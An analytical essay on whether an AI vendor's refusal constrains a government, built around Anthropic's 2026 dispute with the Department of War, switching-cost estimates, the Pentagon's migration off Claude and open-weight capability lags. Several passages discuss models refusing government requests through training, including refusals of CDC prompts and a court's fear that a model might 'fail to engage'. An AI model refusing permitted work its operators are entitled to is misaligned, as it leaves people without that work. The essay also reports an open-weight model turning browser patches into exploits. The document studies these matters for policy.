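# Can one AI vendor's refusal constrain a government that can switch to another?

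## What makes a vendor's refusal a check on a government?

Governments get much of their AI from private companies, some of which forbid certain uses of their products. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe a new kind of dependency in which an army that builds its work around a commercial model also takes on the supplier's policies, its updates and the possibility that it will withdraw. A vendor refusal is a supplier's decision not to sell to a government, or to sell only with some uses forbidden. How much a refusal constrains the government depends largely on whether another supplier will provide what the first one refused.

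The best-known case dates from February 2026. Anthropic, an American company, makes Claude, a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language). It supplied Claude to the Department of War, as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, on condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to remove that condition. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that his department "had many other vendors to choose from". If he was right, Anthropic's refusal did little more than make the department change supplier, though a long and expensive switch would still have kept some uses of AI out of the department's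 reach in the meantime.

### Three forms of refusal

A company can refuse to sell to a government at all. The government then has to replace the model for every task it used it for, including the uncontroversial ones. Anthropic's chief executive gives an example involving firms rather than a state. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

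A usage restriction is a milder form of refusal, a contract or policy term that forbids particular uses of a model the vendor does supply. The model may be able to do the forbidden job, but the government lacks permission, which it can seek by renegotiating with the vendor or by buying another vendor's model. Anthropic's limits on the Department of War were of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit" because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Such a term depends on the customer keeping its word and on whatever remedy the vendor could get if it discovered a breach.

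The third possibility is for the vendor to train the model to decline. Renegotiating the contract does not make such a model comply, so the government needs different weights (the numerical parameters set in training) from the same vendor or a rival. A filter that runs beside the model and blocks requests has a similar effect, but the vendor can switch it off without retraining the model. In 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, the model itself refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked out a fix with its partners and the government.

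Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that encourages Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks for that help. But Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the document does not govern the company's military models, and concludes that the real constraints in the 2026 dispute were contractual.

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a supply chain security statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulat[ing]" the product, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions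 through model training", so a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The worry has some force, since a vendor can always train its next version differently. The evidence that this had already happened is thinner. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and the CDC episode involved a commercial model.

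### What "any lawful use" means

The Department of War wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with the term "any lawful use", or "all lawful purposes", which lets a government use a model for every purpose the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. The department called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put the "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

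The term removes the vendor's separate ground for objecting, so in a doubtful case the government's reading of the law prevails unless a court or legislature steps in. It does not make anything legal that was illegal before. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the department's position as an assertion of sovereign authority, in which the state does not accept that a company's usage policy can override its own judgment of what is lawful. Amodei answers that the law has fallen behind, because US agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life at massive scale. The two sides could agree on what current law allows and still disagree about whether it is a sufficient limit.

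The wording also has a drawback for the buyer. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, observes that the wording shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government.

The government was more hesitant in civilian procurement. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, proposed a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Read literally, the draft would have overridden usage policies and filters but left trained refusals in place. GSA dropped both the licence and the ban on policy-based refusals in June after industry objections (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised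 Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The final clause, effective 19 October 2026, still prevails over vendors' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

### What counts as a substitute

A rival's model is a substitute only if it does the task well enough, the government has permission to use it, and its terms allow the use the first vendor refused.

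Hegseth's remark about other vendors concerned their terms, but a replacement also needs permission to handle the government's data. Fattahi (2026), in *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, wrote on 20 February that Claude was the only frontier model (a model at or near the best capability available) on the military's classified networks. A new model needs accreditation, the security approval for handling government data at a given level of sensitivity, and its maker may need its own clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting. The developer of a foreign model that anyone can download may be in no position to object to how it is used, but rules on origin can exclude the model. GSA's March draft would have banned foreign AI from its contracts.

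Whether a model is good enough depends on the task, and the answer differs for the two uses Anthropic objected to. Amodei argued that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If so, rival frontier models are not reliable enough either, and a vendor that allowed this use still could not supply the department with a reliable system. His objection to mass surveillance mostly assumes that AI would be effective at it, so a competent rival willing to allow it could replace Anthropic immediately.

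If no model meets all three conditions, the company that refuses may be a pivotal supplier, meaning that the others cannot meet demand without it. Its refusal then constrains the government for as long as the company maintains it. Wei and Shu suggest that military buyers check for this in advance by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Their proposal is conceptual, and they did not test it. They allow for a system that continues in a degraded mode, and people using older software are sometimes an alternative too.

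### When switching pays

Suppose that a substitute exists, or soon will. A government that weighs only costs and benefits switches when

v(H − d) > S + g·m

Here v is the monthly value of the refused use beyond that of the next best way of doing the job. Officials count the benefit over a horizon of H months, but the substitute takes d months to work, so the government gains v for only H − d months. Against that gain, S is the one-off cost of switching. The substitute may also be weaker at everything else the old model did, in which case g is the monthly loss and m is the number of months until the substitute catches up.

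Dividing by H − d gives a threshold of (S + g·m)/(H − d) a month. Unless the refused use is worth more than this, the government does better to accept the refusal.

The following figures are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Let S = 60, g = 10, m = 4, H = 24 and d = 7. The costs total 60 + 40 = 100 and the government gets 24 − 7 = 17 months of use, so the threshold is 100 / 17, or about 5.9 a month. If the substitute had worked from the first day, the same 100 would be spread over 24 months and the threshold would be about 4.2. The seven-month wait raises the threshold by about two fifths.

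| Invented case | Costs | Months of use | Threshold per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 17 | 5.9 |
| No delay (d = 0) | 100 | 24 | 4.2 |
| Slower catch-up (m = 8) | 140 | 17 | 8.2 |
| Shorter horizon (H = 12) | 100 | 5 | 20 |

The horizon, H, matters most in this example. If an emergency will end before the substitute works, d is at least as large as H, and no value of v makes switching worthwhile. A refusal can therefore fully constrain a government during a short crisis, even if the same government would readily replace the vendor when planning over two years.

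Governments can change these quantities in advance. The Department of War strategy calls for modular systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", which should lower both S and d. But it also demands the latest models within 30 days of public release, which raises g, because a capability gap matters more to a department that cannot tolerate an older model.

The inequality applies when a vendor restricts some uses and keeps supplying the rest. If the vendor withdraws entirely, the government can't stay with the old model. Withdrawal therefore does more harm at first than a restriction, but it also removes any reason to hesitate over switching. Suppose the permitted work is worth 30 a month. The government loses 210 during a seven-month gap. The remaining 17 months of work are worth 510, or 470 after deducting 40 for the weaker replacement model. That exceeds the switching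 cost of 60, so the government will finish the move.

### Replacing only the refused use

A government can keep the refusing vendor for permitted work and add another only for the refused use. The loss g·m then disappears, because the stronger model keeps doing its existing work, and the one-off cost shrinks to that of setting up a single task. If that cost is 15 (again invented), the threshold falls to 15/17, or about 0.9 a month. A refused use worth 3 a month would easily justify adding a second vendor, but not replacing the first. Even above 5.9, where full replacement beats doing nothing, adding a vendor is cheaper by 85.

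In 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department could choose other contractors and offered to keep supplying Claude for permitted work as long as necessary. PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines* reports his estimate that the company already supported 98 to 99 percent of potential applications. But the department may have valued the remaining one or two percent far more than their number suggests. It ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days.

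A government can have good reasons to pay more for a full replacement. A partial one requires someone to sort permitted uses from forbidden ones, and a single workflow can contain both. National Law Review reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of a system-by-system review. The department had also argued with Anthropic over whether the restrictions covered an overseas military operation, and MeriTalk says this left the department uncertain how the model would perform. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said he needed "a reliable, steady partner". Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic* quotes him adding that he did not want contractors designing weapons with a model that reflected its maker's policy preferences.

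A commander who doubts that a tool will work when needed has reason to value it less, even for permitted jobs. How much less the government should have valued Claude for this reason is disputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban.

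### What the inequality omits

To begin with, the inequality leaves out precedent. It covers one purchase, but the department had just decided to put the same term into all its AI contracts. An exception for Anthropic would have given every later supplier an argument for its own. Fattahi thought the dispute would almost certainly set a precedent for how Silicon Valley supplies national security customers. A government in that position may reasonably fight a restriction on a use it hardly values, because winning helps it in other contracts.

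Pride and politics also affect whether a government switches vendors. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, he called the company radical and "woke" and accused it of trying to dictate how the military fights. Some of this was temper, but it also reflected a principle that Michael repeated after the September ruling, that private companies have no place in the chain of command. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting harder than any major AI company before it, but takes a similar view, arguing that whether AI identifies bombing targets should be decided through legislatures, treaties and democratic publics rather than depend on one chief executive's fortitude. Officials who hold this kind of principle firmly will switch well below the threshold. Politics could also help the vendor, if a government feared the public reaction to the refused use more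 than it wanted the use.

Finally, the inequality takes the vendor's decision as fixed, but a government that can punish the vendor can try to change it. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel supply without the restrictions. If he had succeeded in compelling supply, the department would not have needed a substitute.

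The courts have split on how far such pressure may go. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the department could choose its vendor but that the sweeping measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation. The D.C. Circuit, applying a broader statute, let the exclusion stand. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed that request on 18 November 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

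## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude?

The Department of War had used Claude for almost a year when it decided to stop. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of that year from its rehearing petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, and in September 2025 it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 extended the department's demand to all its AI contracts. Later events show roughly how long a very large user needs to change models.

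### From the ultimatum to the last day of use

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, and two days later Amodei publicly refused to drop the last two restrictions. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the change, and Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation. That night, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, while the American armed forces were still using Claude.

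The Pentagon announced on 5 March that its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk had taken effect (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). An order of 6 March allowed 180 days to remove the company's products.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 18 | Start of the transition still more than a month away |
| 1 May | 63 | Seven companies agree to supply the classified networks |
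| 8 June | 101 | Tests of replacement models still under way |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says "about 90%" has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The department says it has stopped using Claude |

The Pentagon found a willing supplier within hours, but the technical work did not begin for weeks. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, gave the March estimate for the Anthropic products then supporting operations in Iran, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

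*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) dates the next agreements to 1 May. Oracle joined the first seven companies later, according to American Bazaar. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the eight as SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department calls them all "frontier artificial intelligence companies". But Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mostly sell cloud computing, so the department had fewer than eight independent frontier models to choose from.

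Michael said in June that the department had completed roughly two-thirds of the move. MeriTalk also reports his claim that the alternatives were arriving with minimal disruption. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (8 June 2026) describes the department as still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Both accounts can be true if the tests concerned the remaining third. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

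On these figures, the department took about three months to go from two-thirds complete to 90 percent, and then less than four weeks to finish. The percentages are hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. A department that moved its simplest systems first could report 90 percent with much of the difficult work still to do.

The department finished late, but how late depends on the deadline. The six-month window closed at the end of August, and the 180-day order expired on 2 September. MeriTalk gives 29 September as the date by which the department and its contractors had to remove Anthropic's software. The statement of 5 October therefore came between six days and five weeks late.

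### Was Claude still in Maven?

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Palantir runs it as an integrator, a company that builds government systems around models made by others. Analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. The system passed data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. This description comes from the BBC's sources, as relayed by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

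Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October for research, analysis and gathering intelligence. They called it a key tool and described it as part of Maven. One said Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In TVN24's version, the sources say Claude was still in use that last week, but not when it left Maven. Palantir could have moved Maven off Claude in the summer while analysts elsewhere kept using it for other intelligence work, which would be part of Michael's remaining tenth. But Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration with Maven had made it hard to remove quickly, and that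 the Pentagon had only now eliminated it across the whole system.

Michael spoke on the record and had access to the facts, but he had an interest in showing that the department could manage without Anthropic. The BBC's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much of the system those sources saw. Neither side has published usage records. According to both accounts, Claude was still in classified use well into September, more than six months after the ban. The date it left Maven remains uncertain by several months.

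The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely. A spokesperson told MeriTalk in October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" and mentioned no exceptions. But when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for what Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This doesn't rule out other uses. In May he had called Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, "a separate national security moment" that the government was handling as a whole.

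### How well the replacements worked

Michael told reporters in September that the change had "been great". According to Vincent, Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's model, Grok, "way faster than both of them". He gave no test results and did not say which version of Claude those users had in mind. People comparing a new model with one that their employer is phasing out may also prefer the new one just because it is new.

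Another official, speaking anonymously to Vincent, claimed to do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to functions missing from GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and complained of being unable to build agents there (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) or use the platform inside an inbox. Other users evidently had more access, since the Department of War says they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. A better model would not have fixed either of the official's problems, so the remark is better evidence about government computing than about whether the department lost anything by giving up Claude.

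### What the other vendors accepted

By the time Anthropic's deadline expired, the Pentagon had at least one other supplier that was approved for classified settings and had agreed to its terms. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI already had defence contracts and had agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools in any "lawful" scenario. That same week, xAI became the second company, after Anthropic, to be approved for classified settings.

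OpenAI's Sam Altman said on the morning of 27 February that he shared Anthropic's red lines. That night he said the Pentagon agreed with prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and with "human responsibility for the use of force", and that "we put them into our agreement". Reason observes that such an agreement would be identical to the one the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for. About an hour after Altman's evening statement, Jeremy Lewin, the under secretary for foreign assistance, wrote that the contract started from "the touchstone of 'all lawful use'", which xAI had also accepted.

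Altman and Lewin could both have been right, because a contract can permit every lawful use and also record that the law forbids certain uses. Michael had told CBS News the night before that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's prohibitions only repeat those rules, they will loosen whenever the rules do. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and then review it every year. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the government changed the rules.

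OpenAI revised the agreement in March. On 8 July it published a statement of principles, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes. The company says that its defence contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions". On paper this list is longer than Anthropic's. Hegseth's January strategy had set the same day as the deadline for including the "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract.

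It is unclear why the department would accept terms from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic. OpenAI's terms may follow existing law, as Lewin's comment suggests, and so add no new restrictions. The department may also trust OpenAI to leave doubtful cases to officials. The July statement fits that reading, since it says the role of companies like OpenAI is to help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone". Or perhaps the department needed a replacement so urgently that it tolerated some limits. The answer depends on clauses that OpenAI's summary does not reproduce, especially those determining who decides whether a particular project counts as mass surveillance.

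### The refused uses, or only the right to them?

The best clue to what the department wanted is the deal it offered in the last hours of the negotiation. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites a source who said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic the deal when Hegseth announced the designation on social media. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers.

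If the source is right, the two sides disagreed specifically over the analysis of purchased records, which Amodei counted as mass surveillance. An official who considers such purchases lawful can sincerely say that mass surveillance is illegal and still want to analyse the data. Whether OpenAI's ban on "mass domestic surveillance" covers this analysis depends on whose definition the contract uses.

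Published accounts of the migration mention research, intelligence analysis and Maven, all of which Anthropic had permitted. They don't describe the department using a rival's model for mass surveillance of Americans or to run an autonomous weapon. This is weak evidence that it hasn't done so, because the work would be classified. When the department announced the May agreements, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. The department did demonstrably gain a choice of vendors that accept lawful use as the general rule.

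So the 220 days measure how long the department needed to move its permitted work to other models, and they don't set a minimum delay for the uses Anthropic refused. If officials wanted to analyse purchased location data, they could in principle have used Grok as soon as xAI's approval took effect and engineers had set up the task, without first removing Claude from Maven. Anthropic's refusal may have delayed that use by only a few weeks, or not at all if nobody was ready to start.

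If OpenAI's stated ban on use in autonomous weapons means what it appears to mean, the department has one fewer substitute for Claude for that use than for surveillance of doubtful legality. And if current models are as unreliable as Amodei says, the right to use one in autonomous weapons is worth little for now.

### The freedom to choose another vendor

Neither court questioned the department's right to buy AI elsewhere. Even in her 27 August ruling for Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", MeriTalk reports.

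The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September also gives the department some control over its contractors' choices. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a supplier can now count as a risk for limiting functions the government considers necessary. While the designation stands, agencies can require contractors to certify whether they use Anthropic's products and to remove them from covered work. This makes a switch more complete, because a department that controlled only its own purchases might stop buying Claude and still receive it inside a system a contractor had built.

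The litigation does not seem to have slowed the migration. Lin's preliminary injunction was in force for more than five months before her final ruling, and the department kept moving its work throughout. It had transferred about nine-tenths of that work before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so Anthropic could win the case and still not get its customer back. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. According to Foretek, the administration argues that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions.

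### The Pentagon's case against vendor limits

The department can object to a vendor's limits without wanting to do what they forbid. Michael said that the law already barred both uses, and added, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Somebody has to decide the doubtful cases, and officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to elected leaders. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, bases public trust in the armed forces on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process.

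The memorandum also directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Soldiers who plan an operation around a tool have good reason to want this. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted the concern about dependability in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, calling the prospect of unexpected shutdowns "deeply sobering", as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

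The same reasoning applies to every vendor. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and on updates it could in theory push later. OpenAI, Google and xAI train their own models too, so replacing Anthropic with one of them would have left the department dependent in the same way, but on a more agreeable company. Having several suppliers is a better answer. Michael said in September that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any vendor might fall behind the frontier.

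In November Michael gave a further reason, about contractors. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain besides weapons developers. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that it had kept only two restrictions. He may have been thinking instead of Anthropic's general usage policy, which, according to Reason, has prohibited using its models to design or produce weapons since June 2024. That policy would presumably apply to a contractor that bought ordinary Claude, whatever terms Anthropic had offered the department. If so, Michael's concern about contractors was fair, though Anthropic could have addressed it by extending the looser government terms to them.

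The June memorandum turns these objections into procurement rules. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even those that are only subcontractors. But agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year when the relationship is necessary for national security. The administration evidently foresaw that it might sometimes need a vendor whose terms it rejects. Such a vendor could keep both its limits and its contract, at least until the exception expired.

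### A single case, in wartime

The war with Iran probably affected the timetable in both directions, though one case can't separate the effects. Commanders had a strong reason not to interrupt a tool they were using in live operations, which favoured slow removal, while officials had an urgent reason to approve new suppliers. The war also helped the government in court, where the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of prior process partly because the fighting began within days of the dispute. In peacetime, a government might switch with less urgency and get less deference from judges.

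The Pentagon had unusually good alternatives to Claude. Three American companies with advanced models had accepted lawful-use terms before the ban, and the Pentagon was one of the largest buyers in the world. It still needed more than seven months to get Claude out, and integration was a bigger reason for the delay than any shortage of vendors. A smaller state, or one that relied on foreign suppliers, could not assume it would do as well. The Pentagon could not assume this either if it fell out with a company that had a much larger lead over its rivals.

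Claude also kept running, so the department could use it while testing replacements. If the company had withdrawn Claude altogether on 27 February, the armed forces would have entered the war the next day without it and had no replacement for weeks. Hegseth might then have carried out his threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, and the courts would have had to decide a different question.

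## Which government uses need a frontier model?

How much a government loses by using a weaker model depends on the task. Some tasks only need a model that is good enough, and once several models are, it makes little difference which is best. In other tasks, the government faces an opponent who is also improving, so last year's model may no longer be good enough.

### Fixed bars and moving bars

An agency transcribing a phone call needs a transcript accurate enough to search and read, and meeting that standard doesn't get harder as models improve. The same is true of translating and summarising documents, matching a face to a photograph, and record linkage (working out whether entries in different databases concern the same person). Governments did all this before large language models existed, using people or specialised software. A better model mostly makes the work cheaper and more accurate.

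In cyber operations, how capable a model must be depends on the opponent. Attackers need flaws that the defenders have not yet repaired, and defenders with better models repair more of them. Some intelligence and planning work is similar. An analyst trying to see through a deception competes with the people who designed it, but summarizing yesterday's reports requires a level of capability that does not depend on an opponent.

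Suppose the refusing vendor's leading model becomes good enough for a fixed-bar task in January, and the best model available from anyone else is six months behind. The refusal delays the government until July, when a substitute can do the task. After that, the vendor's six-month lead makes no difference to that task. In a contest, however, the government would still be using January's level of capability in July, when its opponent may have the latest model, and it would remain at a disadvantage for as long as the lag lasts.

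This changes the earlier calculation of when switching is worthwhile. With the same invented figures (60 to switch, 10 a month lost to a weaker model, 17 months of use), the refused use had to be worth 5.9 a month if the substitute caught up in four months. If the government's permitted work is a contest in which the substitute never catches up, the government loses 10 a month for all 17 months. The total loss from switching rises to 60 + 170 = 230, so the refused use must be worth about 13.5 a month to justify it. A vendor can therefore have leverage over a use that other models could handle just as well, provided that the government badly wants the vendor's model for something else.

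An opponent's defences are often much weaker than the best available. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai publishes, Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. A government that wants to break into ordinary people's computers may not need a frontier model, even if it needs one against another state's best-protected networks.

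### How far behind are the substitutes?

A government that loses one frontier vendor will usually try another first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, for about a year from March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

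Seven weeks is far shorter than the 220 days that the Pentagon needed to remove Claude. But the figure is for individual models, not companies, and a company that loses first place can regain it with its next release. A model can also hold first place by a margin too small for any user to notice. The index covers only models with enough public test results, so it can miss a better model that a company keeps to itself or shares with a few customers.

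Open-weight models indicate what a government could still use if every frontier vendor refused. To measure how far they lag behind the leading models, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in a study of January 2023 to October 2025. This test is generous to open-weight models because Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

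The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. That fits the stricter estimate better than the headline one.

Even that lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, which compares the two, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag is also only the time since a closed model reached the same level, and the newest closed model can be much better. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored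 51, while the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber work, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and it warns against applying the cyber results to other abilities.

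| What the test covered | Published | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber, two models (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

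The October figure doesn't prove that the cyber gap has widened again, since the two institutes use different tests. Open-weight models appear to have caught up on some cyber skills but remain well behind on others. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the developer's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on finding known flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8. In a six-hour test of building attacks that exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

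The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels of exploit development.

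For tasks that require a fixed level of capability, none of these lags is long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. So a government that can wait a year can probably do any language task that today's best model does well.

### Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, part by part

Each of the two uses that Anthropic refused involves several tasks, which require different levels of model capability. The entries below are judgments about the nature of each task, and testing could show that some of them are wrong.

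| Part of the system | What sets the bar | Is a frontier model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance: transcribing and translating calls | Whether an analyst can use the text | No |
| Surveillance: matching faces and linking records | The errors the agency will accept | No |
| Surveillance: compiling a profile of each person | The errors the agency will accept | Briefly, if at all |
| Surveillance: breaking into phones | The phone's security | Sometimes |
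| Surveillance: finding people who are hiding | Their skill at hiding | Sometimes |
| Weapons: flying to a place and following a vehicle | Terrain and enemy jamming | No, specialised software does this |
| Weapons: telling a target from a decoy or a civilian | The enemy's disguises | Perhaps, and one may not be enough |
| Weapons: judging whether an attack is lawful | The law, and the errors commanders will accept | One may not be enough |

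Most people under mass surveillance don't try to evade it. They carry phones, pay by card and leave the records that Amodei worried about. The capability needed to read those records therefore stays mostly fixed, so a rival's model or an older one can do the work.

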